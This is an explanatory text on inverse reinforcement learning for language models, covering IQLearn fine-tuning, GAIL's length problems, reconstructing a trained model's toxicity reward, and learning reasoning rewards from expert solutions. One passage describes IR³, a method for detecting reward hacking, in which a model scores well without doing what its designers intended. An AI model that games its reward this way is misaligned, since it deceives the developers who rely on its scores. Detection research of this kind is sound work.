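A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues describe this as an MDP. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the state. A demonstration is a prompt with an answer from the expert, usually a person.

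Supervised fine-tuning, the standard way to train on such answers, maximises the probability of each token of the answer given the tokens before it. This is behavioural cloning, and errors can compound because the model, when used, continues its own text instead of the expert's.

IRL learns a reward from demonstrations, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one from human comparisons. In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers, usually both from a model. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on its scores. IRL instead assumes that the demonstrated answers are better than the model's own, so it may reward any difference between them, including irrelevant ones such as length.

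In text generation, transitions are known and deterministic, so the 2008 path formula is exact. But each state contains its whole history, so two states can directly follow the same state only if they differ in just the last token. The links in Fu and colleagues' condition therefore never connect all the states. Even from unlimited text by a causal-entropy writer, one could infer only how much better one complete answer to a prompt is than another, not which tokens produced the reward.

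### Fine-tuning with a penalty on rewards

Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQLearn, a method that learns action values directly and needs no discriminator. For each token in the demonstrations, it minimises

$$-\ln \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \big( v(s) + \ln \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s') \big)^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains, which is ordinary fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the reward that the policy and the state values $v$ imply under Cao and colleagues' formula. The second term therefore penalises large rewards, which is another way to choose among the many rewards that fit.

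A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. Adding 5 to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so cloning does not determine the scores' overall level. IQLearn treats the scores as action values and uses their soft maximum as the value of the state, so it needs no extra network to compute these values.

The researchers tested the method with T5 and PaLM 2 models on summarization, school mathematics and translation. On English-to-German translation, ordinary fine-tuning had a test-set score of 32.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. IQLearn scored 34.6 with $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting that had the best validation score when training used only demonstrations. Gains on the other tasks were mostly small, but IQLearn's answers were more varied. On the smallest model, an IQLearn update took 196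 milliseconds, compared with 189 for ordinary fine-tuning and 451 for GAIL.

The sign of GAIL's reward caused the same trouble in language models as in robotics. A model can end its own text, so negative rewards taught it to stop immediately, while positive rewards often led it to write to the maximum length. Adding ordinary fine-tuning helped, but GAIL remained very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

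Training a language model on its own text with IQLearn increased variety but barely improved accuracy, a smaller benefit than one might expect from the theory of compounding errors. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can't delete a wrong token and return to the earlier state. They supported this with a small navigation task where the agent sometimes slipped. Training the agent on its own attempts raised its success rate by over 11 per cent when it could get back on course, and by much less when it couldn't.

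They also checked whether the learned rewards reflect the quality of an answer. The table gives the rank correlation between an answer's total reward and its score on the task. For these tests, IQLearn's training included some of the model's own answers.

| Task and measure | IQLearn | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, word overlap with a reference | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
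| Mathematics, correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The correlation is lowest for mathematics, where only the final number affects the score. The two higher correlations are with measures of similarity to a reference text, which imitation also rewards.

### Reconstructing a trained model's reward

Researchers can also use IRL to try to infer what a language model's training rewarded, treating the trained model as the expert. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF-style training to make two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. Because they had chosen the reward, they could compare it with the one IRL inferred.

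Their reconstructed reward is a weighted sum of the base model's internal features. The reward should be higher for a non-toxic answer from the trained model than for a toxic answer from the base model, and violations of this ordering count double, as in Ng and Russell's linear program. The abstract reports up to 85 per cent accuracy in predicting human judgements of toxicity, but a figure caption gives 84.2 per cent for the smaller model and 88.5 per cent for the larger one.

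This is weaker evidence of reconstruction than it seems. In the simple demonstration they describe in detail, the researchers used only non-toxic answers as expert examples and toxic ones as the contrast, so the algorithm could learn about toxicity just from how the answers were sorted. The reconstructed rewards also predicted the human labels slightly better than the original reward did, whereas an exact copy would have made the same mistakes.

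*IR³* (2026) compares a trained model with its baseline without relying on such labels. It aims to detect reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. It assumes that training changed the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ according to

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The sum $Z(x)$ over all possible responses is impossible to compute, so *IR³* turns the problem into a guessing game. A reward network sees one response from the trained model among $K$ responses from the baseline and has to pick it out. Under the assumed formula, the probability that response $i$ is the right one is

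$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

because $Z(x)$ and all the baseline probabilities cancel. The network can therefore learn by ordinary classification.

Suppose a driving program turned left and right equally often before training and turns right two times out of three afterwards. The inferred rewards for the two turns differ by $\ln 2$. If it had already turned right two times out of three before training, the rewards would be equal. The method recovers only what training changed, including any side effects. Developers know more about a trained model than about a human expert because they chose the training algorithm, but the formula is exact only if training reached its optimum.

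### Learning to reason from expert answers

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding them when a program, called a verifier, confirms the final answer. Many questions have no verifier but may have good answers from experts. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) therefore trains a model to reason and answer while a critic learns to distinguish its answers from the expert's. The set-up resembles GAIL, except that the critic compares answers and also learns to reason before it decides. The paper also describes earlier work by Sun and van der Schaar, who showed that a classifier trained by IRL can choose the best of a model's several answers to a question.

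*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts AIRL to written reasoning. The learned reward can score a whole solution, a section of it or each small step. The same reward trains the model, ranks its answers and locates its errors, without anyone labelling individual steps.

As with single tokens, the demonstrations can't determine how a solution's total reward is divided among its steps. But a reward that only encodes the expert's policy may be enough to find errors, because a step an expert would almost never take is a good place to look for a mistake.
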